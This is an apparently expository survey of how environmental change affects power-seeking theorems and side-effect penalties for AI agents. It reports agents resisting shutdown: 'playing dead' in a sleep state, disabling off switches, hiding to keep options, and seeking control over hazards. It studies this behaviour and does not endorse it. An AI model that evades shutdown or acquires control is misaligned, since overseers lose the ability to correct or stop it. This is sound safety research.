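Even a match that would hold in every season can fail if change affects some places more than others. Suppose one road leads to a single destination and another to a junction with three exits, each leading to a different destination. The four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent knows them. Each destination is equally likely to be the best, so the junction is the better choice with probability 3/4. (With independent rewards from the same distribution, as Turner and colleagues show, a statement about most rearrangements becomes an ordinary statement about probability.)

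Now let each exit close with probability *q* after the agent arrives but before it chooses. A closed exit pays nothing, and the single destination never closes. If all three exits close together, the junction is worth (1 − *q*)*M*, where *M* is the highest of its three rewards. The reward of the single destination is uniform, so the chance that it falls below any number between 0 and 1 is that number. Since *M* averages 3/4, the junction is better with probability

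3(1 − *q*)/4,

which is below one half once *q* exceeds 1/3.

If the exits close independently, the agent takes the best one that is still open. It gets the highest reward with probability 1 − *q*, the next with probability *q*(1 − *q*) and the lowest with probability *q*²(1 − *q*). These rewards average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the junction is better with probability

(1 − *q*)(3 + 2*q* + *q*²)/4,

which is below one half only when *q* exceeds about 0.54.

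The result is different if the single destination can also close with probability *q*. When the exits close at the same time, both roads lose the same fraction of their value, and the probability stays at 3/4. When they close independently, the probability rises to 1 − 1/[4(1 + *q*)(1 + *q* + *q*²)], because only the junction has spare exits. The table shows how often the junction is the better choice.

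| Chance of closing | Exits close together, single destination safe | Exits close independently, single destination safe | Exits close together, single destination also at risk | Exits close independently, single destination also at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 20% | 60% | 69% | 75% | 83% |
| 40% | 45% | 59% | 75% | 89% |
| 60% | 30% | 46% | 75% | 92% |

Change therefore reverses the usual tendency to choose the junction only when it is more likely to close the junction's exits than the single destination. If the exits always close at the same time, the junction stops being the more likely choice once its exits are less than two-thirds as likely to stay open as the single destination.

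Adding exits helps only if they close independently. With ten exits and a closing probability of 60 percent, the junction is better 77 percent of the time if the exits close independently and 36 percent of the time if they close together. If they close together more than half the time, no number of exits can make the junction better more than half the time. The agent must also see the closures before it chooses. If an exit can close only after the agent has committed to it, the spare exits don't help, and independent closures do as much harm as exits closing together.

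A small difference in exposure hardly matters on average but can matter a great deal for particular goals. If the junction's exits all close at once 5 percent of the time, the junction is still better with probability 71 percent. But suppose the four rewards are 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 in some order. The junction is then worth at most 0.95 × 0.93, or about 0.88, and the single destination is better in all 24 orders. Under the theorems, no reward function has a majority of rearrangements favouring the smaller set, but this guarantee can fail when exposure is even slightly unequal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that irregular randomness in the dynamics can make their matching condition hard to satisfy.

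### Whether a change of goal redirects the agent

Turner and Tadepalli rely less on the details of the environment. Their theorem concerns procedures that use parameters, such as a reward function, to choose an outcome from one of two sets, *A* or *B*. A procedure is retargetable from *A* to *B* if, whenever its parameters make it favour *A*, rearranging them can make it favour *B*. If *n* rearrangements each do this, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, even from different starting settings, then at least *n* times as many parameter settings favour *B* as favour *A*.

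In a simplified Pac-Man example, the player can die immediately, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If a reward function makes death best, swapping death's reward with either fruit's makes survival best. At least twice as many rearrangements of the rewards therefore favour survival than death. The player doesn't have to be optimal, since the same argument works for one that always picks the worst outcome. The argument fails for a player that chooses death whatever its parameters are.

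This theorem contains no transition function, so it doesn't require a fixed one. It also allows a restricted set of goals, provided the rearrangements stay within the set. It therefore covers a herder whose rewards depend only on place, if one matching of places fits every season.

But the environment still affects whether a change of goal redirects the agent. Suppose the single destination is worth 0.9 and the best exit 0.8. With fixed roads, swapping these rewards sends the agent to the junction. If all the exits close at once 40 percent of the time, the swap raises the junction's value only from 0.48 to 0.54, so the agent still prefers the single destination, now worth 0.8.

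A learning agent may also fail to respond because it doesn't know what it can reach. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm that explores too poorly to leave the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so rewards in other rooms can't change what it does. They argue that better learning algorithms will usually be more retargetable. Drift could work against this, as in the two-room example, where outdated observations kept the agent from crossing.

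Turner and Tadepalli distinguish between redirecting an agent's actions and redirecting the outcomes it aims for. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless it climbs down a ladder. Most goals about later outcomes favour the ladder over the four other actions. If the dynamics change, a different action may keep the player alive, so an observer who knows only that agents tend to keep outcomes available can't predict what the player will do.

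### Small changes to an environment

In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment will also accept it in a slightly different one. They start with an MDP in which every policy within ε of the best achievable value reaches a shutdown state in fewer than *N* steps on average. They prove that in any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches a shutdown state in fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead".

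A bisimulation metric measures similarity here, treating two states as close if the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar states. A policy plays dead by going to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. Suppose a change adds a sleep state that gives 0.001 more reward per step than shutdown. One action in the sleep state has a 0.1 percent chance of waking the agent. The two states are very close by this metric, but the best policy may now be to sleep and never shut down. An arbitrarily small change can have this effect, so whether a state is irreversible can matter much more than the size of the change suggests.

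The theorem compares two fixed MDPs and doesn't cover an environment that keeps changing. Applying it repeatedly would cover only a short period. Even if no opportunity to play dead ever appeared, the margin ε would halve with each change, and after ten changes it would be less than a thousandth of its original size.

Gunter and colleagues have a separate result for fixed policies that don't depend on a reward function. Their main example is a language model whose states include numerical representations of its input text. If similar inputs produce similar outputs, they can put an upper limit on how quickly the probability of not shutting down rises as inputs move away from those in testing. This result suits changes in what an agent encounters better than changes in what it wants. Because the policy is fixed, the agent can learn only if its memory counts as part of the state.

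### More choices or less chance

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that an agent with randomly picked desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. An earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, concludes that these biases don't support most of Bostrom's list, and that we shouldn't think such an agent more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources.

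A choice might be less likely to be best if its outcome is random. Suppose an agent can choose either of two certain outcomes or an even gamble between two others, and its values for all four are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. Each certain outcome is best about 35 percent of the time, and the gamble about 29 percent. The gamble's value is the average of two draws, so it is less likely to be very high.

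Drift can bring this bias into conflict with the bias towards more choices, because a plan that relies on later options has more time to go wrong. The example of the closing exits shows this conflict, but it also shows that chance alone need not reverse the result. Suppose the value of being stranded at the junction is drawn at random like every other value, instead of being fixed at zero. If the exits all close at the same time, the junction is better with probability 3/4 − *q*/4, which never falls below one half. The earlier reversal at *q* = 1/3 happened because closure was both likely and bad.

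The two biases can also favor the same road, when the one with more choices carries less risk of ending up with nothing. If every destination, including the single one, closes independently half the time, an agent at the junction finds something open seven times in eight, while an agent at the single destination finds it open only half the time.

### Decision trees with no fixed dynamics

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* does not assume fixed dynamics. It uses finite decision trees, in which an agent makes choices, chance events have known probabilities, and only the final outcomes have value. A path through a tree never returns to an earlier point, so a road that is open on Monday can be closed on Tuesday. A tree can therefore represent any known pattern of change over a finite horizon.

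From each position in a tree, the agent can bring about a set of probability distributions over outcomes, called lotteries. In the simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if its set contains all the other's lotteries and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the position with more power. By this definition, learning which exits will close can never reduce the agent's power if it gives up nothing to learn this.

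Few real choices meet such a strict condition, so he also allows outcomes to swap places, much as Turner and colleagues swap states. If one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one.

With fixed roads, the junction contains a relabelled copy of the single destination. If there is even a 1 percent chance that all the junction's exits will close, the junction no longer contains that copy, because the single destination offers a certain outcome and the junction can't. Neither position then has more power than the other. If the single destination can also close, with the same probability and the same result, the junction contains the copy again.

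Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents with random goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the others equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that likes every outcome but one should choose the first position, where it is certain to avoid the bad outcome, instead of having a 5/6 chance of avoiding it. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position is more attractive therefore depends on whether agents generally like most outcomes or only a few.

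He thinks predictions are more reliable for agents that could bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty, because almost any goal would make that ability attractive. Changes outside an agent's control prevent it from having that ability. If all the exits close 40 percent of the time, no plan that goes through the junction can reach a chosen destination more than 60 percent of the time.

When roads can close, agents may also have a new reason to seek power, which is to control the closures. Keeping the exits open would raise the junction's value from (1 − *q*)*M* to *M*. An agent already at the junction should therefore be willing to give up as much as *qM* for that control, whichever destination it prefers.

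## Change as a form of discounting

If a flood could destroy the junction and every destination at once, the agent would lose all later reward whichever road it took. A hazard of this kind has the same effect as impatience. Suppose the agent has a discount factor *g*, and on each step there is a chance *h* that all later reward ends. A reward *t* steps away is still there with probability (1 − *h*)ᵗ, and the agent multiplies it by *g*ᵗ because of the delay. Its present value is therefore the reward times

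[*g*(1 − *h*)]ᵗ.

The agent should plan as if there were no hazard and its discount factor were *g*(1 − *h*). If *g* is 0.99 and the hazard *h* is 5 percent, this effective discount factor is 0.94. An agent with discount factor γ looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so the hazard shortens its horizon from 100 steps to about 17.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that an MDP with a discount factor of γ gives every policy the same value as an undiscounted one in which the agent has a 1 − γ chance of dying on each step. In continuous time, a constant hazard rate λ corresponds to a discount factor of e^(−λ). A firm that may lose a project to a rival can therefore add the hazard rate to its interest rate.

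Some biologists and economists think animals discount the future because a reward may disappear before they can collect it. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, give the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows may arrive and eat them all. If the berries need ten days and the crows have a 5 percent chance of coming each day, the blackbird should value the berries at about 60 percent of what they will be worth when ripe.

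### Detours to better options

Suppose an agent can settle at one destination now, or travel for *k* steps without reward and then settle at the best of three others. The four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent knows them. If *d* is the effective discount factor and *M* is the highest of the three rewards, the detour is better when the single destination's reward is below *d*ᵏ*M*. Since *M* averages 3/4, this happens with probability

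0.75 × *d*ᵏ.

The table shows this probability when *g* is 0.99.

| Hazard per step | 1-step detour | 5-step detour | 10-step detour | 20-step detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 71% | 68% | 61% |
| 1% | 74% | 68% | 61% | 50% |
| 3% | 72% | 61% | 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 67% | 42% | 24% | 7% |

A one-step detour remains the more likely choice until the hazard exceeds about 33 percent, but for a ten-step detour the threshold is about 3 percent. Adding destinations raises the probability that the detour is the better choice, but never above *d*ᵏ, because the best of *n* rewards averages *n*/(*n* + 1), which is always less than 1. With a hazard of 10 percent, a detour of more than six steps is usually the worse choice, however many destinations it leads to.

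This matters for Theorem 6.13, which covers only agents that maximize their long-run average reward and so are indifferent to delay. If we put the hazard in the transition function, every policy eventually ends in the same terminal state, and we can't use the theorem to distinguish between them. If we put it in the discount factor, the agent is no longer indifferent to delay, and the theorem doesn't apply.

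Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with discount factors close to 1 also tend to seek power by accumulating resources. They prove that POWER changes continuously as the discount factor approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at 1 still does so just below it. They leave open whether the actions that tend to be optimal at 1 also tend to be optimal just below it. In the detour example, a longer detour requires an effective discount factor closer to 1. It must be above 0.67 for a detour of one step, 0.96 for ten and 0.996 for a hundred.

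Proposition 6.9, which compares futures with matching timing, holds at every discount factor, so a hazard that is the same everywhere doesn't affect it. If the single destination were also *k* steps away, the hazard would reduce both values by the same fraction, and the best of three would still be better 75 percent of the time. But the majority can shrink. For example, an agent with an effective discount factor of zero cares only about the next state, so at the fork between the two rooms, left and right are equally likely to be optimal if the rewards are independent and identically distributed.

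### When the hazard is unknown

The biologist Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that an agent that is unsure of a constant hazard should not discount at a constant rate. Suppose it thinks low hazards are more likely than high ones, with a probability density that falls exponentially and a mean of *m*. Its chance of surviving for *t* steps is then

1/(1 + *mt*),

which is known as hyperbolic discounting. With a mean of 5 percent, the chance of surviving 100 steps is 17 percent, compared with 0.7 percent if the agent knows that the hazard is 5 percent. The agent reaches the distant future mainly if the hazard turns out to be low. If it can take 1 now or wait for 10, it should be willing to wait up to 46 steps when it knows the hazard and up to 180 when it doesn't.

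Fedus and colleagues tested this in an environment called Pathworld, where path number *i* takes *i*² steps and ends in a reward of *i*. If the agent knows the hazard is 5 percent, the third path is best, at nine steps. If the hazard is unknown with a mean of 5 percent, the fourth and fifth paths tie for best, at 16 and 25 steps. A learning agent with hyperbolic discounting estimated the value of each path accurately. An agent with a single discount factor of 0.975 could pick the right path but misjudged the paths' values overall. The advantage was small when the true hazards came from a uniform distribution instead, with a mean squared error of 0.235 for hyperbolic discounting and 0.266 for the single factor. In a set of Atari games, acting on hyperbolic values made no significant difference.

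An agent that survives also learns that the hazard is probably low. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) therefore makes the best policy depend on how much time has passed, whereas Fedus and colleagues' policy stays the same. If the expected hazard starts at 5 percent, it falls to 2.5 percent after 20 steps and 0.8 percent after 100. With no other discounting, the longest detour with at least an even chance of being worthwhile grows from 10 steps to 20 and then to 60. So the agent becomes more inclined to seek distant options the longer it survives. This assumes that the hazard is constant, because past survival is weaker evidence of a low hazard if the hazard may have risen since.

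Dasgupta and Maskin point out that people often do the opposite. For instance, they save for Christmas early in the year and then spend the money on a summer holiday. Dasgupta and Maskin explain such reversals by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive, not about the hazard.

### POWER at different planning horizons

Experiments on small grids show how the horizon affects where POWER is highest. The researchers gave every cell an independent random reward between 0 and 1, found the best policy, and averaged the results over many reward functions. On a three-by-three grid, the centre had more POWER than the corners because it was closer to the other cells.

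In a maze, an agent with a discount factor of 0.01 had the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and the least at dead ends. All the junctions had about the same POWER, since rewards beyond the adjacent cells counted for almost nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, POWER was highest in a few cells near the middle of the maze. One junction there was at most seven steps from any cell, while another with the same number of exits was at least ten steps from the far corner. The pattern was similar on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

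By the equivalence, a hazard should shift a far-sighted agent's preferences from central positions towards nearby junctions. But reducing a discount factor from 0.99 to 0.01 would take a hazard of about 99 percent per step, so the maps for short-sighted agents show an extreme case. The maps for far-sighted agents can also mislead, because each map's colours run from its lowest to its highest POWER, however small the difference. The central cells are best, but a far-sighted agent loses little by being elsewhere in a maze where it can always turn back.

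### Inaccurate models

Change can also shorten the best planning horizon by making an agent's model inaccurate. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that estimate the transition function from data and plan with a discount factor γ, although their true discount factor is a higher *g*. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them, its loss is at most

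(*g* − γ)/[(1 − *g*)(1 − γ)] + 2/(1 − γ)² × √[log(2*SAN*/δ)/(2*n*)]

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, *n* is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state, and *N* is the number of policies that could be optimal under some transition function.

The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, and it vanishes when γ equals *g*. The second is the loss from trusting a faulty model, and it grows with γ. When γ is zero, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so only one policy can be optimal (if there are no ties) and errors in the transition function do no harm. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, and the agent is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the data.

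They tested this on 1,000 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The agents learned from 5 to 50 journeys of ten steps each. The best discount factor for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. These environments probably favour short horizons, because each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so an agent rarely needs a long plan to reach another state. But the same pattern appeared in a larger problem where the agent knew the dynamics and planned by sampling possible futures. An intermediate search depth was always best, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

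*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) replicated the result for random MDPs. It also found that the formula predicts the best horizon poorly, since it gives a horizon with no lookahead when there are fewer than about 50,000 observations of each action. The agent did about as well when it planned as if some of its own actions would be random as when it planned over a shorter horizon.

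*POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to modelling a changing environment. Its agent faces a series of tasks that differ only in their transition functions, and combines data from the current task with an average over earlier ones. The best planning horizon lengthens with more data, more tasks and greater similarity between tasks. However, the transition functions all stay close to a fixed centre, so old data never become as misleading as they would if the dynamics kept drifting in one direction.

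More recent results mostly agree. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) supports shorter horizons, especially when the agent can't observe the full state. *HaM-World* (2026) tests planning with a learned model on four control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four, and looking 20 steps ahead instead of the usual 6 reduced performance on three of them by 9 to 86 percent.

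The accuracy of individual predictions alone doesn't determine how far ahead an agent should plan. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three models on one navigation task and finds that the model that predicted the next step least accurately was by far the best for long plans. The models also differed in how much of the past they used, which may explain the result.

An inaccurate model and a hazard call for different responses. A hazard makes distant rewards worth less. An agent with a poor model still values those rewards fully, and looks less far ahead only because its long plans are unreliable. Better data would therefore lengthen the agent's horizon and could make it more interested in distant options, but would not reduce a hazard such as a flood.

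### Changes that discounting can't represent

A risk of change is equivalent to discounting only if the change ends all later reward and the agent's actions don't affect how likely it is.

Many changes replace rewards without ending them. Suppose a ten-step detour leads to three destinations, each destination pays once, on arrival, and each step carries a 10 percent chance that new random rewards replace all the old ones. If the agent can see the three rewards after the detour and then choose, the detour is better 68 percent of the time. This is the same as if nothing changed, because the best of three rewards averages 3/4 whether they are old or new. If the agent has to pick one of the three before setting out, the detour is better 53 percent of the time. If the same event ended all reward, the detour would be better 24 percent of the time. An agent that treated every change as the end of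 all reward would therefore settle too early.

A hazard may also affect only some options. Suppose the agent settles for good, and a 1 percent hazard threatens it only at the single destination. A ten-step detour is then better 96 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent if the same hazard applies everywhere. No single discount factor can represent a hazard that differs between options. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* describes a framework in which the discount factor can depend on the time, current state, action and next state.

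The equivalence is most misleading when the agent can reduce the hazard. Suppose it has settled, and could give up *k* steps of reward to build a flood wall that removes the hazard permanently. This is worthwhile if

*d*ᵏ > (1 − *g*)/(1 − *d*).

When *g* is 0.99, the agent should give up to 8 steps of reward to remove a hazard of 0.1 percent, up to 34 steps for a hazard of 1 or 3 percent, and up to 20 steps for a hazard of 10 percent. A very small hazard does too little harm to justify a long effort, and a large one will probably strike before the wall is finished.

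The size of the agent's reward cancels out of this condition. Any agent that receives a positive reward while it continues and nothing afterwards should build the wall, whatever its goal. If an agent can't affect a 3 percent hazard, it is roughly indifferent, on average over goals, between taking a ten-step detour and settling at once. If it can remove the hazard, any agent with this kind of reward has a reason to spend up to 34 steps gaining control over the hazard.

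The hazard then belongs in the transition function, where the agent's actions can affect it. If the agent can remove the hazard completely, some policies never reach the terminal state, and Turner and colleagues' result that average-reward agents tend to avoid shutdown is relevant again. If the agent can only reduce the hazard, every policy eventually reaches that state and has the same long-run average reward, so the theorem is no reason to expect the agent to reduce it. Yet an agent with a *g* of 0.99 should give up as many as 17 steps of reward to cut the hazard from 3 percent to 1 percent.

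Removing a hazard also makes other options more attractive. Once the 3 percent hazard is gone, the agent's horizon lengthens from about 25 steps to 100, and the probability that a ten-step detour is worthwhile rises from 50 to 68 percent.

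## Measuring lost options when the world changes by itself

The agent that built a flood wall was protecting its own rewards, but people who design AI agents worry that an agent will destroy options its reward function leaves out. An impact measure is a penalty meant to prevent this. On each step, the agent receives its task reward minus β times the penalty, where the designer chooses β. With a suitable β, an agent carrying a box across a room will walk around a vase instead of knocking it over, but an agent making an omelette will still break the eggs.

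The penalty compares the agent's current state with another state, called the baseline. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 if the agent can no longer reach the baseline and 0 if it can. An agent whose task requires one irreversible step then has no reason to avoid others, because the penalty is the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

### What counts as a loss

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed adding up the losses over all states. The reachability of state *y* from state *x*, written *R*(*x*; *y*), is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where *N* is the number of steps the journey takes. If γ is 1, this is just the probability of ever arriving. The relative reachability penalty is

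(1/*n*) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0),

where *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the baseline, and the sum runs over all *n* states *y*. Only decreases count, so an agent can't make up for closing one option by opening another.

In one test, a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing it sideways is irreversible because the agent ends up on the other side, but pushing it into a corner makes many more states unreachable. Agents with the relative reachability penalty pushed the box sideways, while agents with the simplest penalty took the shorter path and pushed it into the corner.

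Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. Their method is attainable utility preservation. If *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could earn under auxiliary function *i* after taking action *a*, the penalty is

Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing. They divide this by the total the agent could earn under all the auxiliary functions after doing nothing, then multiply it by a weight λ. If finishing the task ends the episode, the agent can earn nothing more under any of the functions, so the divided penalty is 1. With a task reward of 1, finishing is then worth 1 − λ, and an agent with a λ above 1 never finishes.

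Like POWER, this measure covers many goals at once. In the tests, just five random auxiliary functions were enough to prevent side effects. *Low impact agency* (2023) groups both measures into a family of measures that add up differences in value between the current state and the baseline. The main difference between the two is that attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains.

### Three baselines

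Using the starting state as the baseline causes problems when the world changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 tests include a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a certain square, which takes the same time whether or not it touches the dish. With this baseline, both measures led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because otherwise the customer would eat it and every state containing the dish would become unreachable.

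Another baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline causes a problem when the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent continues to be penalized for having saved it. In the tests, agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Relative reachability avoided this when γ was 1, because moving the vase was then reversible and carried no penalty.

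Turner and colleagues introduced a stepwise baseline, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on this step only. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward. Delayed effects require an addition to this baseline. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whether or not the agent does anything on the next step. Both papers' methods therefore project the actual state and the baseline state forward, assuming that the agent does nothing further, and compare the projections.

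The table shows how five versions of the two measures did in three of Turner and colleagues' tests. All five passed the other two tests, which involved a crate and a person in the agent's way.

| Version | Lets people shut it down | Doesn't undo its rescue of a vase | Doesn't stop a pallet on its way to a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting state | No | Yes | No |
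| Attainable utility, agent never acted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, only decreases count | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, agent never acted | No | No | Yes |

These agents planned nine steps ahead with perfect models. An agent that learned without a model failed the shutdown test even with the stepwise baseline. Its penalty for disabling the off switch was tiny because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable it. The shutdown result for the starting-state baseline may also depend on the details, since Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with that baseline did not disable the switch.

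The stepwise baseline also has a weakness. Suppose an agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent receives the penalty for breaking the vase as soon as it opens the door, whatever it does next. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The never-acted baseline gives it a reason, because the vase would have stayed intact if the agent had never acted.

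Doing nothing is also a poor standard for tasks that need constant control. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. An agent penalized only for making things worse than a crash can spill coffee all over the car without penalty.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

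Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) used a bonus instead of a penalty in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Each future task is to reach a randomly chosen state. The agent's bonus is proportional to the average of γᵏ over all such tasks, where *k* is the number of steps the agent would need to complete the task from its current state.

On its own, this bonus also encourages interference, because the agent earns more if the sushi stays uneaten. The remedy is to imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start, and to pay the bonus for a task only when both agents have completed it. If the second agent needs *m* steps and nothing is random, the bonus becomes

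min(γᵏ, γᵐ).

The agent can't raise this above γᵐ, which is what it gets by doing nothing, so it gains nothing by interfering. In worlds without randomness, the incentives are the same as for relative reachability with the never-acted baseline.

In the sushi test, the agent interfered once per episode without the second agent and never with it. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the second agent and 0.05 times with it. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, an agent that earned a bonus only for being able to return to the start caused three side effects per episode, while the neural network version caused about one. Calculating the bonus exactly for this puzzle needed too much memory.

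This method allows the agent to undo its own effects, so it will close the front door but may also put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe, not just for the rescue. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing its task has a reason to avoid shutdown.

### The flood and the bridge

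Suppose an agent can reach ten locations, each a state with equal weight. Four of them lie across a river, and tonight a flood will destroy the only bridge. Because the state doesn't record whether the bridge is standing, the flood changes the transition function. To keep the numbers simple, let γ be 1 for reachability, so each location counts as 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't.

With the starting state as the baseline, an agent that does nothing loses four of the ten locations and incurs a penalty of 0.4 on every step after the flood. If it diverts the flood, it incurs no penalty. It should therefore give up as much as 0.4β of task reward per step to save the bridge. That may be welcome, but the agent would have the same reason to obstruct a council that wanted to demolish an unsafe bridge. A future-task bonus without the second agent has the same effect, because losing the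 bridge lowers the average over the ten locations from 1 to 0.6.

With the never-acted baseline, the bridge is gone in both worlds and the idle agent receives no penalty. But nobody can observe the world in which the agent never acted, so someone has to predict it, including the flood. The table shows the relative reachability penalty per step when the prediction is right and when it comes from an outdated model.

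| What happens | Starting state | Never acted, correct forecast | Never acted, model expects no flood | Never acted, model expects a flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flood comes and the agent does nothing | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The agent diverts the flood | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No flood is coming and the agent wrecks the bridge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The agent is penalized for damage the river did if the model was made before the river began to flood, and it can wreck the bridge without penalty if the model was made before a new dam ended the floods.

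The stepwise baseline limits unfair penalties because each comparison starts from the latest real state, so an idle agent is penalized for an unexpected flood at most once. In attainable utility preservation, the idle agent gets no penalty, because the formula subtracts the estimate for doing nothing from itself. Missed penalties are harder to correct. If the agent wrecks the bridge on a night when its model wrongly predicts a flood, it gets a very small penalty, and from the next step onwards the baseline has no bridge either. Correcting the model later won't restore the missing penalty, though it would with the never-acted baseline.

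These errors could easily arise in practice. In their future-task experiments, Krakovna and colleagues predicted the effect of doing nothing from what had happened when the agent did nothing before. In states where the agent had never tried doing nothing, they assumed that nothing would change. This works as long as the conveyor belt keeps moving the same way. If the belt sped up, the baseline would be wrong until the agent had replaced its old observations.

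### Floods that may or may not come

Random change makes it harder to say what would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere when the person is going to knock over the vase, and it shouldn't break the vase itself when the person isn't. The researchers would therefore like to compare the agent's effects with what would have happened anyway on that particular occasion, but it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation, where a programmer can replay the same random events.

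In a chaotic environment, any action can change the weather, so a single imagined history will differ greatly from the real one. An agent penalized for every difference will either do nothing or need a β so small that it can do serious damage. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead, averaging over all disturbances the agent doesn't cause.

Comparing probabilities solves that problem but can miss harm. Suppose the flood has a 10 percent chance of coming. An agent that prevented every flood but wrecked the bridge itself one time in ten would leave the probabilities unchanged, so it would receive no penalty.

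### Which dynamics define reachability

Even with a perfect forecast, we still have to choose which transition function to use for reachability. Suppose the flood is two days away and the locations across the river are three days away. The agent can still reach them under today's dynamics, but not under the forecast, because the flood will come first. Under the forecast, then, the agent loses nothing by wrecking the bridge now. Using the forecast is the better way to measure the agent's own options. But people who live closer to the bridge could still have crossed it, and neither measure counts their options directly.

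The forecast can also set a sensible price for closing an option that would soon have closed anyway. In Krakovna and colleagues' stepwise version, the projection gives less weight to later steps. If the agent judges reachability at each step by the dynamics of that step, wrecking a bridge that would have stood for *n* more steps costs

0.4 × (1 − γⁿ),

where γ now sets the weight on later steps. At a γ of 0.99, this is 0.04 if the flood is 10 steps away, 0.25 if it is 100 steps away and 0.4 if it never comes. An agent that used today's dynamics throughout would pay 0.4 in every case.

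Worst-case planning can make the agent less cautious here. If a flood is possible, the lowest reachability of the far locations is zero whether or not the agent wrecks the bridge, so wrecking it counts as no loss. Averaging over outcomes with a 10 percent chance of a flood would instead give a loss of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, where 0.4 is the loss if there is no flood.

A better method is to calculate the whole penalty under each plausible transition function, using the same function for both states, and then apply the highest result. The penalty for wrecking the bridge is then 0.4, and the penalty for doing nothing is still zero. If the set of plausible functions is large, however, almost any action will look harmful under one of them, and the agent may do very little.

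### Should the agent pay for saving the bridge?

With a correct forecast and the never-acted baseline, relative reachability does not penalize diverting the flood. If gains count as well as losses, as in attainable utility preservation, diverting the flood incurs a penalty of 0.4, the same as wrecking a sound bridge, which seems perverse. Lindner and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost should do so, although an impact penalty would discourage it.

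Turner and colleagues penalize gains in options as well as losses, because an agent that is about to lose nearly all its options when people switch it off can preserve them by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone won't discourage this. In their tests, the versions that penalized only losses disabled the off switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same result with the never-acted baseline.

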